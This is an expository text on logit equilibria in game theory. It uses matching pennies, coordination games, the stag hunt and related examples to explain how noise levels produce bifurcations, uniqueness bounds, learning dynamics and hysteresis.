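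Average play close to one half is hard to reconcile with the low-temperature cycle, in which the frequencies swing between 19% and 81%. It could mean that the subjects chose noisily enough for the equilibrium to be stable, or that they used information beyond their opponents' past frequencies. It is weaker evidence against a small cycle just below the critical temperature, because the frequencies in such a cycle stay close to one half and the number of rounds played must grow nearly 40-fold to complete one lap.

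## A coordination game: when one equilibrium becomes three

If Column, like Row, wins when the coins match, matching pennies becomes a coordination game.

| | Column shows Heads | Column shows Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows Heads | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| Row shows Tails | −1, −1 | +1, +1 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: both players show Heads, both show Tails, or both mix evenly. It has three logit equilibria when the temperature is below 1 and one when the temperature is 1 or higher.

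### From two equations to one

Let m₁ = 2p − 1 be Row's probability of Heads minus that of Tails, and m₂ = 2q − 1 the same difference for Column. An even mix is then 0 and certain Heads is 1. Heads pays Row 4q − 2 = 2m₂ more than Tails, and the logit formula simplifies to

m₁ = tanh(λm₂).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that has slope 1 at zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Column has the same incentives, so m₂ = tanh(λm₁). (In matching pennies this second equation has a minus sign, which leaves the even mix as the only solution.)

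The two values must be equal. If m₁ were larger than m₂, tanh(λm₁) would be larger than tanh(λm₂). But the first of these is m₂ and the second is m₁, so m₂ would be larger than m₁, a contradiction. Every logit equilibrium therefore solves

m = tanh(λm).

One solution is m = 0. Any other solution is a value of m where the curve tanh(λm) meets the straight line m. For positive m, the curve starts with slope λ and bends downward. If λ is at most 1, the curve stays below the line, so there is no positive solution and, by symmetry, no negative one. If λ is greater than 1, the curve starts above the line but ends below it, because tanh never reaches 1. Since the curve only bends downward, it crosses the line just once, so there is exactly one positive solution and, by symmetry, exactly one negative solution of the same size.

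At T = 1/2, the solutions of m = tanh(2m) are 0 and about ±0.958, so both players show Heads with probability 0.5, 0.979 or 0.021.

| Temperature | Probability of Heads in each equilibrium | Coins match in the outer equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | 50% | – |
| 0.99 | 41%, 50%, 59% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 24%, 50%, 76% | 64% |
| 0.75 | 11%, 50%, 89% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2%, 50%, 98% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 0.03%, 50%, 99.97% | 99.9% |

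The outer probabilities are the same as in the four-step cycle of matching pennies, because in both games a player's bias toward one side has to produce an equally large bias in the other player's reply.

### The pitchfork

On a graph of the equilibria against temperature, a single line splits into three at T = 1, like the prongs of a fork. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation. The outer prongs separate quickly. For small z, tanh z is about z − z³/3, so just below the critical temperature the outer solutions are approximately

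m = ±√(3(λ − 1)/λ³).

Because of the square root, lowering the temperature by just 1%, from 1 to 0.99, moves the upper equilibrium from 50% to 59% Heads.

The threshold arises because the players reinforce each other's shifts. Suppose both are mixing evenly and Column's probability of Heads rises by one percentage point. Row's logit response then rises by λ points, and Column's response to Row rises by λ² points. These reactions die out if λ is below 1, but grow until the response curves flatten if λ is above 1. In matching pennies, one of the two reactions has the opposite sign, so a shift by Column toward Heads leads Column to shift back toward Tails.

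The even mix also loses its stability at T = 1. Near this mix, under the smooth best-response dynamics, any difference between the players' strategies shrinks in proportion to exp(−(1 + λ)t), while a bias they share changes in proportion to exp((λ − 1)t). The shared bias grows when T is below 1 and fades slowly when T is just above 1. At T = 1.1, it takes about 7.6 units of time to halve, compared with 0.69 in matching pennies.

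At the outer equilibria each player's gain is λ(1 − m²), which is only 0.17 at T = 1/2, so both are stable. Kianercy and Galstyan show that whenever a symmetric two-action game has three symmetric logit equilibria, the middle one is unstable and the other two are stable. Which of the two the players reach depends on where they start.

If the players have different temperatures, there are three equilibria when the product of the two temperatures is below 1 and one otherwise. For example, if one player's temperature is 2, the equilibrium is unique as long as the other's is at least 1/2.

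### When one side is more attractive

The pitchfork depends on Heads and Tails being equally attractive. Suppose that each player gets a bonus B for showing Heads, whatever the other player does. The equation becomes

m = tanh(λ(m + B/2)),

and the curve shifts to the left. As the temperature falls, the equilibrium that exists at high temperature now moves smoothly from the even mix toward Heads, without splitting. The other two equilibria appear together, away from this path, at the temperature where the curve first touches the line. This is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation.

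A small bonus matters most near the critical temperature. The game keeps its three equilibria if the bonus is below 0.53 at T = 0.5, but at T = 0.9 the bonus must be below 0.043. Kianercy and Galstyan calculate this boundary for symmetric equilibria in all symmetric two-action games. The boundary is two curves that meet at a sharp point, or cusp, which corresponds to the game without a bonus at T = 1.

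This affects the method of selecting a Nash equilibrium by following the principal branch. With any positive bonus, the branch leads to both players showing Heads. Without a bonus, it splits into three at T = 1. The middle branch leads to the unstable even mix, and nothing in the payoffs favours one outer branch over the other. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that the selection is unique for generic games, and the game without a bonus is one of the exceptions they exclude.

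A pitchfork can also occur when the players disagree about which side is better. If Row gets the bonus for Heads and Column gets an equal one for Tails, their preferences balance. Kianercy and Galstyan give an example in which the players' mixed Nash strategies are 1/3 and 2/3.

### Why enough noise always leaves one equilibrium

Every finite game has exactly one logit equilibrium when the temperature is high enough, because the response map is then a contraction. Wang gives a version of the proof with the best possible constant for games whose payoffs are linear in the other players' probabilities, including all two-player games.

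Start with how strongly choices react to payoffs. Suppose a player chooses action i with probability yᵢ, and its payoff changes by a small amount vᵢ. The probability then changes by

λyᵢ(vᵢ − v̄),

where v̄ is the average of the payoff changes, weighted by the current probabilities. To see how large the whole reaction can be, let the list of payoff changes have length 1, meaning that their squares add up to 1. The length of the reaction is then at most λ times the largest possible variance of the payoff changes, again weighted by the probabilities. A variance is never more than a quarter of the squared range. The squared range here is at most 2, since (vᵢ − vⱼ)² is never more than 2(vᵢ² + vⱼ²). The variance is therefore at most 1/2. It reaches that limit when two actions are equally likely and their payoffs move by the same amount in opposite directions.

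Wang notes that this bound, half the one used in older proofs, is a known property of the logit formula (also called softmax), and that the new step is applying it to the feedback in a whole system.

The strength of that feedback from probabilities to payoffs is measured by the norm of the payoff matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. But the norm can depend on parts of the payoffs that don't affect anyone's choice. Suppose Row receives an extra 10 whenever Column shows Heads, so that Row's payoffs in that case become 11 and 9 instead of 1 and −1. The difference in payoff between Row's two actions is unchanged, but the norm rises from 2 to about 14.2, and the older proof would guarantee uniqueness only for T above about 14.2.

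Wang removes such effects with a projection, which subtracts the simple average of each player's payoff changes from each of those changes. The projection also allows only changes in probability that add up to zero, since no others are possible. Let k be the norm of what remains. In the coordination game, moving a probability of 0.01 from Tails to Heads raises the opponent's payoff from Heads by 0.02 and lowers the payoff from Tails by 0.02. The payoff changes are twice the probability changes, so k = 2. Row's extra 10 does not affect k because the projection removes it.

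The response map multiplies the length of each small piece of the straight line between any two profiles by at most ½λk, so it multiplies the distance between the profiles by at most ½λk too. If λk < 2, the map is a contraction, and there can be only one logit equilibrium. The older condition required λ times the full norm to be less than 1. Wang replaces the 1 with 2 and the full norm with the projected one.

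In games with three or more players, payoffs can depend on products of the other players' probabilities, so the strength of the feedback can vary across profiles. The argument still works if k is the maximum strength over all profiles. This maximum is finite in every finite game, so a high enough temperature always makes the logit equilibrium unique.

### An exact bound and a cautious one

Matching pennies and the coordination game both have k = 2, because reversing one player's payoffs changes the direction of the feedback but not its strength. Wang's condition is therefore λ < 1, or T > 1, in both games.

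For the coordination game this is exact, apart from the critical temperature itself, where the tanh equation still has only one solution. It also proves that the constant 2 cannot be improved in a condition that uses only λ and k, since uniqueness fails as soon as λk exceeds 2. (In Wang's own example the threshold is λ = 2. The stakes there are half as large, since a match pays 0 and a mismatch −1.)

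For matching pennies, the condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Even so, no contraction argument can prove uniqueness below T = 1, because a contraction would also guarantee convergence when players jump to their full logit responses in every round, and below T = 1 such players enter the four-step cycle.

Wang's theorem also guarantees convergence for players who adjust smoothly. In the rings with one mismatcher, k is 2 for any number of players, so convergence is guaranteed above T = 1, half the temperature that the theorem of Hussain and colleagues requires. For long rings, this bound is nearly exact.

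The bound is stricter than necessary when only one player influences the other. If Row cares about Column's choice but Column is indifferent to Row's, Column's mix is fixed and Row has a single logit response to it. The equilibrium is therefore unique at every temperature, however large k is. Wang compares the bound with Dobrushin's criterion, which uses a table of how strongly each player can influence each other player, ignoring whether the influence is positive or negative. The equilibrium is unique if the table's largest eigenvalue is below 1. With one-way influence that eigenvalue is zero, so the criterion guarantees uniqueness at any temperature. But it can miss uniqueness when positive and negative influences partly cancel. Wang constructs games in which the response map at least halves every distance, yet Dobrushin's criterion gives no guarantee with eight or more players.

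### Using the direction of the feedback

A different argument gives the right answer for both two-player games. Rewrite m₁ = tanh(λm₂) as

T·artanh(m₁) = m₂,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The left side is the cost in entropy of moving m₁ slightly further from an even mix, and the right side is the gain in payoff. Suppose that there are two logit equilibria, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between their values of m₁ and m₂. The slope of artanh is never less than 1, so multiplying the difference between the two versions of Row's equation by Δ₁ gives

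TΔ₁² ≤ Δ₁Δ₂.

For Column, the left side is TΔ₂². The right side is Δ₁Δ₂ in the coordination game and −Δ₁Δ₂ in matching pennies. Now add the two inequalities. In matching pennies the right sides cancel, which leaves T(Δ₁² + Δ₂²) ≤ 0. Both differences must then be zero, so the equilibrium is unique at every positive temperature. In the coordination game the sum is

T(Δ₁² + Δ₂²) ≤ 2Δ₁Δ₂.

The right side is never more than Δ₁² + Δ₂², so the differences must be zero if T > 1.

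The condition of Hussain and colleagues also takes account of direction, because their measure of how far a game is from zero-sum, σ, is zero for matching pennies. For the coordination game, σ is 4 and the condition requires T > 2, twice the true threshold. Wang's estimate of the curvature of entropy is twice the usual one, and using it would remove this gap.

Both arguments use a result, which Hussain and colleagues credit to Emerson Melo, that a logit equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each player's payoff includes T times the entropy of that player's strategy. Conditions for a unique Nash equilibrium can therefore be applied to logit equilibria. In *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (2018), Melo derived such a condition for players who interact with their neighbours on a network. It relates the concavity of the players' payoffs to the strength of their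 interaction and the lowest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. In *On the uniqueness of quantal response equilibria* (2022), he studied noisy choice using variational inequalities, which compare equilibria in much the same way as the argument above. That paper also covers nested logit, in which the shocks to similar actions can be correlated. With logit noise, the concavity comes from the entropy term, so raising the temperature has the same effect as making the payoffs more concave.

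The role of the eigenvalues is easy to see if each player chooses one side of a coin and plays it against every neighbour, with the usual stakes of ±1. Summing the players' inequalities shows that, if everyone wants to match, the equilibrium is unique when T exceeds the network's largest eigenvalue. If everyone wants to mismatch, it is unique when T exceeds minus the lowest eigenvalue. Both thresholds are exact, because further equilibria exist below them.

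| Network of 10 players | Threshold if all want to match | Threshold if all want to mismatch | Best bound from Hussain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One player linked to the other nine | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In the fully linked group, players who want to match all push one another in the same direction, so it takes a lot of noise to keep them from settling on one side. When players want to mismatch, their effects on one another mostly cancel. Just below T = 1, two of them can favour opposite sides while the other eight mix evenly, because the pair's effects on the other eight cancel.

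### Strict equilibria at low noise

Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, prove general results for both high and low temperatures. They study games with very large populations, where payoffs can be any smooth function of the shares of people choosing each action. At high enough temperature, every such game has one logit equilibrium, and smooth best-response dynamics lead to it from every starting point. Their proof is again a contraction argument, but it does not need linear payoffs. They also note that it is enough for T to exceed the largest rate at which payoffs change with the shares. For the ±1 games that rate is 2, so this bound is as conservative as the older one.

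They show that when the temperature is low enough, there is a stable logit equilibrium near every strict Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which anyone who deviates does strictly worse. This logit equilibrium converges to the Nash equilibrium as T goes to zero. The equilibria of the minority game that no logit equilibrium approaches are not strict, because one player is indifferent.

The coordination game at T = 1/2 illustrates the proof. If each player shows Heads at least 90% of the time, each logit response is between 96% and 98% Heads. The response map therefore maps this region into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem the region contains a logit equilibrium. The response curves have a gain of at most 0.3 there, so this equilibrium is the only one in the region and is stable. The same reasoning applies near Tails.

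A game with two or more strict Nash equilibria therefore has several logit equilibria at low temperature and only one at high temperature, so a bifurcation must occur in between. The two theorems do not determine the temperature at which it occurs or what form it takes. Cianfanelli and Como simulate a version of rock-paper-scissors in which matching the opponent gives a higher payoff than winning, which makes all three actions strict equilibria. At T = 0.2, the population settles near one of the three actions, depending on where it starts, and at T = 1 it always ends at the even mix. At T = 0.5, some starting points lead to a lasting cycle.

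## A coordination game: which equilibrium learning reaches

Below T = 1, the game in which both players win when their coins match has three logit equilibria. Players who learn gradually end at one of the outer two, where both mostly show the same side. Where they start determines which one they reach. In some coordination games, a period of high temperature can permanently move players from one equilibrium to another.

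### Two basins and the line between them

The outer two equilibria are stable and the even mix is not. Kianercy and Galstyan give a general stability test for two-action games. At a logit equilibrium, the dynamics have eigenvalues −1 ± √g, where g is the product of the two players' gains, so the equilibrium is stable if g is below 1 and unstable if g is above 1. At T = 1/2, g is 4 at the even mix and about 0.03 at the outer equilibria, where both players show Heads with probability 97.9% in one and 2.1% in the other.

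The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which play ends there. In this game, the line p + q = 1 separates the two basins. To see why, let s = p + q − 1 and let R be the logit response, which is the same function for both players. Adding the two equations of the smooth best-response dynamics gives

ds/dt = [R(p) + R(q) − 1] − s.

If s is zero, then q = 1 − p. Because Heads and Tails are equally attractive, R(1 − p) = 1 − R(p), so the bracket is also zero and play stays on the line. If s is positive, the bracket is positive, so s can never fall to zero and play that starts above the line stays above it. The area argument from matching pennies shows that this play converges to an equilibrium, which must be the one near Heads. Play that starts below the line ends near Tails, and play that starts on it ends at the unstable even mix.

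Suppose both players start by showing Heads with probability 0.6 at T = 1/2. Each player's logit response to 0.6 is 0.69, so both probabilities rise. They reach 0.72 after one unit of time, 0.84 after two and 0.90 after about 2.8, and they approach 0.979. If both players start at 0.4 instead, the probabilities fall symmetrically and approach 0.021.

The players do not have to agree at the start. If Row starts by showing Heads with probability 0.9 and Column with probability 0.2, the probabilities sum to 1.1 and both players end near Heads, although Column strongly favoured Tails at first. If Column starts at 0.05 instead, the sum is 0.95 and both end near Tails.

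When the players have different temperatures, the boundary still passes through the even mix but tilts. Near that point, a player's initial bias counts in proportion to the square root of the opponent's precision. For example, if Column's temperature is a quarter of Row's, Row's bias counts twice as much as Column's, because Column reacts more strongly to Row's bias than Row does to Column's.

### When early choices decide

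In smooth fictitious play, the players' actual choices are random, so their record can cross the line.

Suppose that after 10 rounds at T = 1/2, both players have shown Heads 6 times. On average, their shares of Heads will rise, reaching 90% after about 160 rounds, but a few unlucky choices could still turn them toward Tails. If we treat the response curves as straight lines near the even mix, all the future random steps together have the same effect as a single shift in p + q with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Since p + q is 0.2 above its value at the even mix, the players have roughly a 5% chance of ending near Tails. If they had the same shares after 100 rounds, the standard deviation would be only 0.04, and the chance would be on the order of one in a million.

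The convergence theorem of Benaïm and Hirsch applies to this game, so the record settles at one of the three equilibria with probability one. They also proved that the record has probability zero of converging to a linearly unstable equilibrium, meaning one with an eigenvalue whose real part is positive, and a positive probability of converging to each linearly stable one, wherever the players start. Logit noise makes any finite sequence of choices possible, so the players can produce, by chance, a long record close to any stable equilibrium. By then the remaining noise may be too weak to move the record away.

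This is true even if everyone would be better off at another equilibrium. Benaïm and Hirsch point out that at every stage, players still have a positive probability of converging to the less efficient outcome. The theorem does not give the size of that probability, and in the example above it quickly becomes negligible.

Players never stop making mistakes. Near the Heads equilibrium at T = 1/2, both show Tails together about once every 2,200 rounds. Benaïm and Hirsch proved that every combination of actions occurs infinitely often, but each mistake has little effect on a long record of play.

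The theorem concerns the limit, which play may take very many rounds to approach when the temperature is just below 1. A small shared bias grows in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power λ − 1. Doubling the bias takes twice as many rounds at T = 1/2, but about 500 times as many at T = 0.9. An experimenter who watched a few hundred rounds at T = 0.9 could easily conclude that the players had settled at the even mix, although the probability that they stay there forever is zero.

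### Four classes of games in which play settles

Before 2002, convergence proofs for smooth fictitious play covered only games with two actions per player. Hofbauer and Sandholm extended them to four classes of games with any number of actions.

| Class | Defining feature | Where smooth fictitious play ends |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum games | One player's gain is the other's loss | The unique equilibrium |
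| Symmetric two-player games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy | A mix of all the actions resists any small group of invaders | The unique equilibrium, if all players come from one population |
| Potential games | All players have the same payoff, apart from amounts they cannot influence | A stable equilibrium, if no eigenvalue at any equilibrium has zero real part |
| Supermodular games | Moving to a higher action pays more when others do so too | An equilibrium, if it is unique or the strategies have at most two dimensions |

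(The equilibria are those of the noisy game. The results hold for a wide range of payoff shocks, including logit.)

The coin-matching game is a potential game whose potential is the players' common payoff plus T times the sum of their entropies. When a player moves toward their logit response, their own payoff plus T times their entropy rises, and because the payoff is shared, the potential rises too. The potential therefore rises along every path until play reaches an equilibrium. At T = 1/2, it equals 0.69 at the even mix and 1.02 at each outer equilibrium. The even mix is a saddle because moving away from it lowers the potential if the players' biases are opposite and raises it if they agree.

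The game is also supermodular, so the dynamics preserve order. If both players start out more inclined to Heads in one run than in another, they remain more inclined to Heads in that run. Hofbauer and Sandholm use this property to show that almost every starting point leads to an equilibrium.

The exceptions lie on the boundaries between basins. In one example, at least five players stand in a ring and each wants to match the next. The two outcomes in which everyone chooses the same side are stable, and almost every start leads to one of them. But when the noise is low enough, play that starts exactly on the boundary usually approaches a cycle. With five players and stakes of ±1, this happens below a temperature of about 0.31. The slightest push off the boundary sends play to one of the two stable equilibria, unlike in Jordan's game, where the cycle attracts nearby play.

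The supermodular result has conditions because Hofbauer and Sandholm could not rule out that the random process follows such a boundary forever. Michel Benaïm conjectured that the process cannot do this and proved it under additional assumptions. Benaïm and Hirsch had already shown that the record converges in coordination games with three players and two actions each.

The outcome of learning also depends on whether the players have separate roles. In a game where everyone wants to mismatch, suppose pairs come from a single population and everyone learns from the same record. A shift toward Heads then makes Tails more attractive, so the population always returns to an even mix. If Row and Column come from two separate populations, one can specialise in Heads and the other in Tails. Swapping the labels of Column's actions turns this two-population game into the coin-matching game, which has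 two stable equilibria below T = 1.

### The stag hunt

In the coin-matching game, nothing in the payoffs favours one side. The stag hunt is a coordination game in which the two outcomes differ. Each player hunts either a stag, which takes two hunters, or a hare. Kianercy and Galstyan use these payoffs:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 6, 6 | 0, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

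If the other player hunts stag with probability x, stag pays 6x and hare pays 3x + 2(1 − x), so the advantage of stag is 5x − 2. The game has three Nash equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or both hunt stag with probability 2/5. In a logit equilibrium both players must again use the same mix, which satisfies

T ln(x/(1 − x)) = 5x − 2.

| Temperature | Stag: hare equilibrium | Stag: middle equilibrium | Stag: stag equilibrium |
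|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 37% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 33% | 99.7% |
| 0.7 | 11.7% | 23% | 98.5% |
| 0.8 | – | – | 97.3% |
| 1 | – | – | 93.6% |
| 2 | – | – | 65% |

As the temperature rises, the hare equilibrium and the unstable middle equilibrium move closer until they merge and disappear. Where they merge, the two sides of the equation have the same slope, so T = 5x(1 − x). The equation and this slope condition both hold at x = 0.176 and T = 0.726. Above this temperature, only the stag equilibrium remains.

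The boundary between the basins passes through the middle equilibrium and slopes downward, since a more optimistic Row can make up for a more pessimistic Column. Raising the temperature moves the boundary toward the hare equilibrium and shrinks that equilibrium's basin. If both players start by hunting stag with probability 35%, they end up hunting hare at T = 0.25, where the threshold for reaching the stag equilibrium is 37%, but stag at T = 0.5, where it is 33%. More noise leads to the better outcome here because players who err more often give each other more reason to hunt stag.

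Stag survives because it is risk-dominant. In a symmetric two-action game, this means it is the better choice against an opponent who plays each action with equal probability. Here, the average payoff against such an opponent is 3 for stag and 2.5 for hare.

A risk-dominant equilibrium can be worse for both players. If hare always paid 4, both players would still prefer to hunt stag together, which pays 6. But against an opponent equally likely to choose either, hare would pay 4 and stag only 3. Hare would then be the risk-dominant equilibrium, and above a temperature of about 0.64 it would be the only equilibrium.

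### Heating and cooling

Imagine a large population at T = 0.5 in which most hunt hare and 2.2% hunt stag. If the temperature rises slowly, the share hunting stag climbs to 11.7% at T = 0.7 and 17.6% at T = 0.726. Just above that, the equilibrium the population was following no longer exists, and the share rises to about 98%. If the temperature then falls back to 0.5, the population stays at the stag equilibrium, where 99.7% hunt stag, instead of returning to hare.

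This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. In the stag hunt it works in only one direction, because the stag equilibrium exists and is stable at every temperature. Once play has moved there, heating and cooling both players together cannot return it to the hare equilibrium.

The temperature only has to stay high until the population crosses the basin boundary for T = 0.5, which is 33%. The population can then complete the change after cooling. Reaching the boundary takes about 4 units of time at T = 1. It takes about 27 at T = 0.74, because play moves very slowly past the place where the hare equilibrium has just disappeared. If the temperature drops back to 0.5 before the population crosses the boundary, the population returns to hare.

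The behaviour of players who average over their whole record is much harder to change. After 1,000 rounds of hunting hare, these players would have to stay at T = 1 until about round 52,000. Raising the temperature is therefore a more plausible way to change behaviour in populations that respond to recent play.

*Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010) proposes using taxes to change the temperature. A tax that takes a fixed share of every payoff has the same effect on choices as more noise. In the stag hunt at T = 0.5, a tax above about 31% would eliminate the hare equilibrium, and the government could abolish the tax once the population had moved.

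Wolpert and colleagues use the example of the battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which the players prefer different meeting places. Expected payoffs, plotted against the two players' precisions, form a folded surface. Slowly imposing and then removing a separate tax on each player can move play from one fold to another. On one such path, Column gains throughout, but Row loses at first and gains later. They suggest compensating Row with money borrowed against the eventual gains. When they reverse the signs of all the payoffs, they also find paths on which every small step benefits both players.

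The same folds can be dangerous, because when play is near the edge of a good fold, a small disturbance can push it off, and restoring the original conditions does not bring it back. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that a society may do well to stay away from such edges, even if that lowers total payoff. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* proves that folds and cusps are the only catastrophes (the mathematical term for such sudden changes) in two-player, two-action logit games.

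The tax proposal assumes that people's temperature stays the same when their payoffs shrink. If their temperature falls too, a tax would have less effect than these calculations suggest.

### Which equilibrium the principal branch selects

Players who start near random play and lower the temperature slowly follow the principal branch, provided it has no turning points. In the stag hunt, they end up hunting stag. In the coin-matching game, the branch splits, and chance determines whether they end up playing Heads or Tails.

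A more general definition of risk dominance also covers games in which the players have different payoffs. At each pure equilibrium, each player would lose some amount by deviating alone, and the equilibrium where the product of the two losses is larger is risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, the products are 3 × 3 = 9 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare.

Sources disagree on whether the principal branch always leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Turocy's working paper *A Dynamic Homotopy Interpretation of Quantal Response Equilibrium Correspondences* states that it does in two-player, two-action games, for any form of noise with a certain monotonicity property. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) show in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* that it does not always do so.

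Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, show that the branch leads to an equilibrium if its losses from deviating have both a larger product and a larger sum than the other equilibrium's. The result applies to every kind of noise that treats players and actions alike, including logit with a common temperature. The condition holds in every game in which both players prefer the same action against a random opponent. If one equilibrium has the larger product and the other the larger sum, the theorem doesn't determine which one the branch reaches.

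An example of that kind shows that Zhang and Hofbauer are right about logit noise. Suppose that each player chooses A or B, and both get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose A, each gets 3. If both choose B, Row gets 1 and Column gets 8. The product of the two players' payoffs is 9 for A and 8 for B, so A is risk-dominant, but the sum is 6 for A and 9 for B.

| Temperature | Row plays A | Column plays A |
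|---|---|---|
| infinite | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 53% | 39% |
| 2.28 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 12% | almost never |

The principal branch leads to B. Against a random opponent, Column's advantage from B is 2.5, while Row's advantage from A is only 1. As the temperature falls, Column therefore shifts heavily toward B before Row has moved far toward A. Once Column plays A less than a quarter of the time, Row prefers B as well. Risk dominance does not capture this effect, because multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a constant changes both products by the same factor. The scaling does affect logit equilibria, because it changes how sharply that player responds to payoff differences.

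Suppose the players start from the same even mix but learn at a temperature very close to zero. Row moves toward A and Column toward B at the same speed, so p + q stays at 1. Column will switch to A when Row's probability of A passes 8/11, or 73%. Column then still plays A 27% of the time, just above the 25% at which Row would switch to B. Column therefore switches first, and both end at A. In this limit, learning from an even mix always leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, so players whose temperature falls slowly and players whose temperature is near zero from the outset can reach different equilibria from the same start.

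The form of noise can also affect which equilibrium is selected. For a noise model based on logarithms, Zhang and Hofbauer show that the branch leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of the square roots of the payoffs. In this example that is again B, whose sum is 3.83 against 3.46.

If the players' temperatures can change separately, the order of cooling matters too. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, study a game in which Row gets 10 if both choose the first action and 5 if both choose the second, while Column gets 2 and 4. The product of the two players' payoffs is 20 in both cases, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. With Row's temperature at 1 and Column's at 2, there is a stable equilibrium in which Row chooses the first action only 5% of the time. Raising Row's temperature to 5 and then lowering it back to 1 moves play to an equilibrium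 in which Row chooses the first action 99.7% of the time.

This works only because Column is fairly noisy. When Row is very hot and plays almost at random, Column prefers the second action but still chooses the first with some probability. Row favours the first action if that probability is above 1/3, which happens when Column's temperature exceeds 1/ln 2, about 1.44. Below that temperature, heating and cooling Row leads both players to the second action. Yang and colleagues prove that a planner who controls both temperatures can select either equilibrium in games like this one, where the players prefer different actions against a random opponent. If they prefer the same action, as in the stag hunt, heating and cooling can only lead to the equilibrium in which both play it.

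## A game with one Nash equilibrium and three logit equilibria

Raising the temperature removes logit equilibria in the coordination games above, but in some other games it can also create them. The game below has one Nash equilibrium. It has three logit equilibria at temperatures between about 0.010 and 0.28, and one at lower or higher temperatures.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
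| Row plays Up | 1.01, 1 | 0.01, 0 |
| Row plays Down | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Up is a dominant action for Row, meaning that it gives a higher payoff than Down whatever Column does. Column's best response to Up is Left, so the only Nash equilibrium is for Row to play Up and Column to play Left. Up's advantage over Down is 1.01 if Column plays Left but only 0.01 if Column plays Right. Column gains 1 from Left if Row plays Up but loses 3 if Row plays Down. Right always gives Column zero, so Left is the better choice only if Row plays Up more than 75% of the time.

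### Checking the three equilibria

Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up's expected advantage is q + 0.01 and Left's is 4p − 3, so a logit equilibrium solves

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(q + 0.01)/T)) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−(4p − 3)/T)).

At T = 1/8, Row's advantage divided by the temperature is 8q + 0.08, and Column's is 32p − 24. The reader can check an equilibrium by calculating Column's response q to its value of p, and then Row's response to that q, which should equal the original p.

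| Equilibrium | p | 32p − 24 | Column's response q | 8q + 0.08 | Row's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5213 | −7.32 | 0.0007 | 0.085 | 0.5213 |
| Middle | 0.6740 | −2.43 | 0.0808 | 0.726 | 0.6740 |
| Near-Nash | 0.9997 | 7.99 | 0.9997 | 8.08 | 0.9997 |

The game has no other logit equilibria, because a result by Yang and colleagues implies that a two-action game in which one player has a dominant action has at most three.

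Each player earns about 1 on average in the near-Nash equilibrium, but almost nothing in the cautious equilibrium.

### How noise creates the extra equilibria

If Column always plays Right, Up is better for Row by only 0.01. At a temperature of 1/8, that advantage is so small that Row plays Up only 52% of the time. Left would then lose Column 0.92 on average, so Column avoids it, which keeps Up's advantage close to 0.01. If Column almost always plays Left, Up's advantage is about eight times the temperature, so Row hardly ever plays Down and Left is safe for Column.

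Row's action is dominant only if payoffs are all that matters. The logit equilibria are the Nash equilibria of a modified game that includes an entropy bonus. In that game, when Column plays Right, Row loses very little payoff by mixing, and the bonus more than makes up for the loss. Raising the temperature can therefore add Nash equilibria to the modified game without adding any to the original.

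The original game is also very close to one with many Nash equilibria. If Row's payoffs from Up were 1 and 0 instead of 1.01 and 0.01, Row would be indifferent whenever Column played Right. Every profile in which Column plays Right and Row plays Up at most 75% of the time would then be a Nash equilibrium. The extra 0.01 eliminates these equilibria, but players who are too noisy to notice it can still end up near one of them.

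### The limits of the temperature range

The extra equilibria appear and disappear in pairs, at temperatures where the cautious and middle equilibria merge. There the product of the two players' gains equals 1, which for this game means

4p(1 − p)q(1 − q) = T².

Solving this together with the two equilibrium equations gives T = 0.0104 (with p = 0.727 and q = 0.0001) and T = 0.279 (with p = 0.587 and q = 0.088). The game has three logit equilibria between these temperatures, two at each of them, and one at any other temperature.

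| Temperature | Cautious: Up, Left | Middle: Up, Left | Remaining equilibrium: Up, Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | – | – | both over 99.99% |
| 0.02 | 62%, almost 0% | 73%, 1.0% | both over 99.99% |
| 0.125 | 52%, 0.07% | 67%, 8.1% | 99.97%, 99.97% |
| 0.25 | 55%, 3.8% | 62%, 11.5% | 98%, 98% |
| 0.3 | – | – | 96%, 94% |
| 0.5 | – | – | 67%, 35% |
| 1 | – | – | 59%, 34% |

At the lower limit, Row becomes precise enough to respond to the 0.01 payoff difference. If Column never played Left, Row would play Up 75% of the time at T = 0.01/ln 3, or 0.0091, and Left would then be worth playing. The extra equilibria disappear at a slightly higher temperature because Column starts to play Left by mistake as Row's probability of Up approaches 75%, which gives Row more reason to play Up.

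At the upper limit, Column's mistakes are much more common. Just below T = 0.279, Column plays Left about 9% of the time although its expected payoff is negative. These mistakes raise Up's advantage from 0.01 to about 0.1. With a little more noise, Row plays Up often enough to make Left less risky, so Column plays Left more and the cautious equilibrium disappears.

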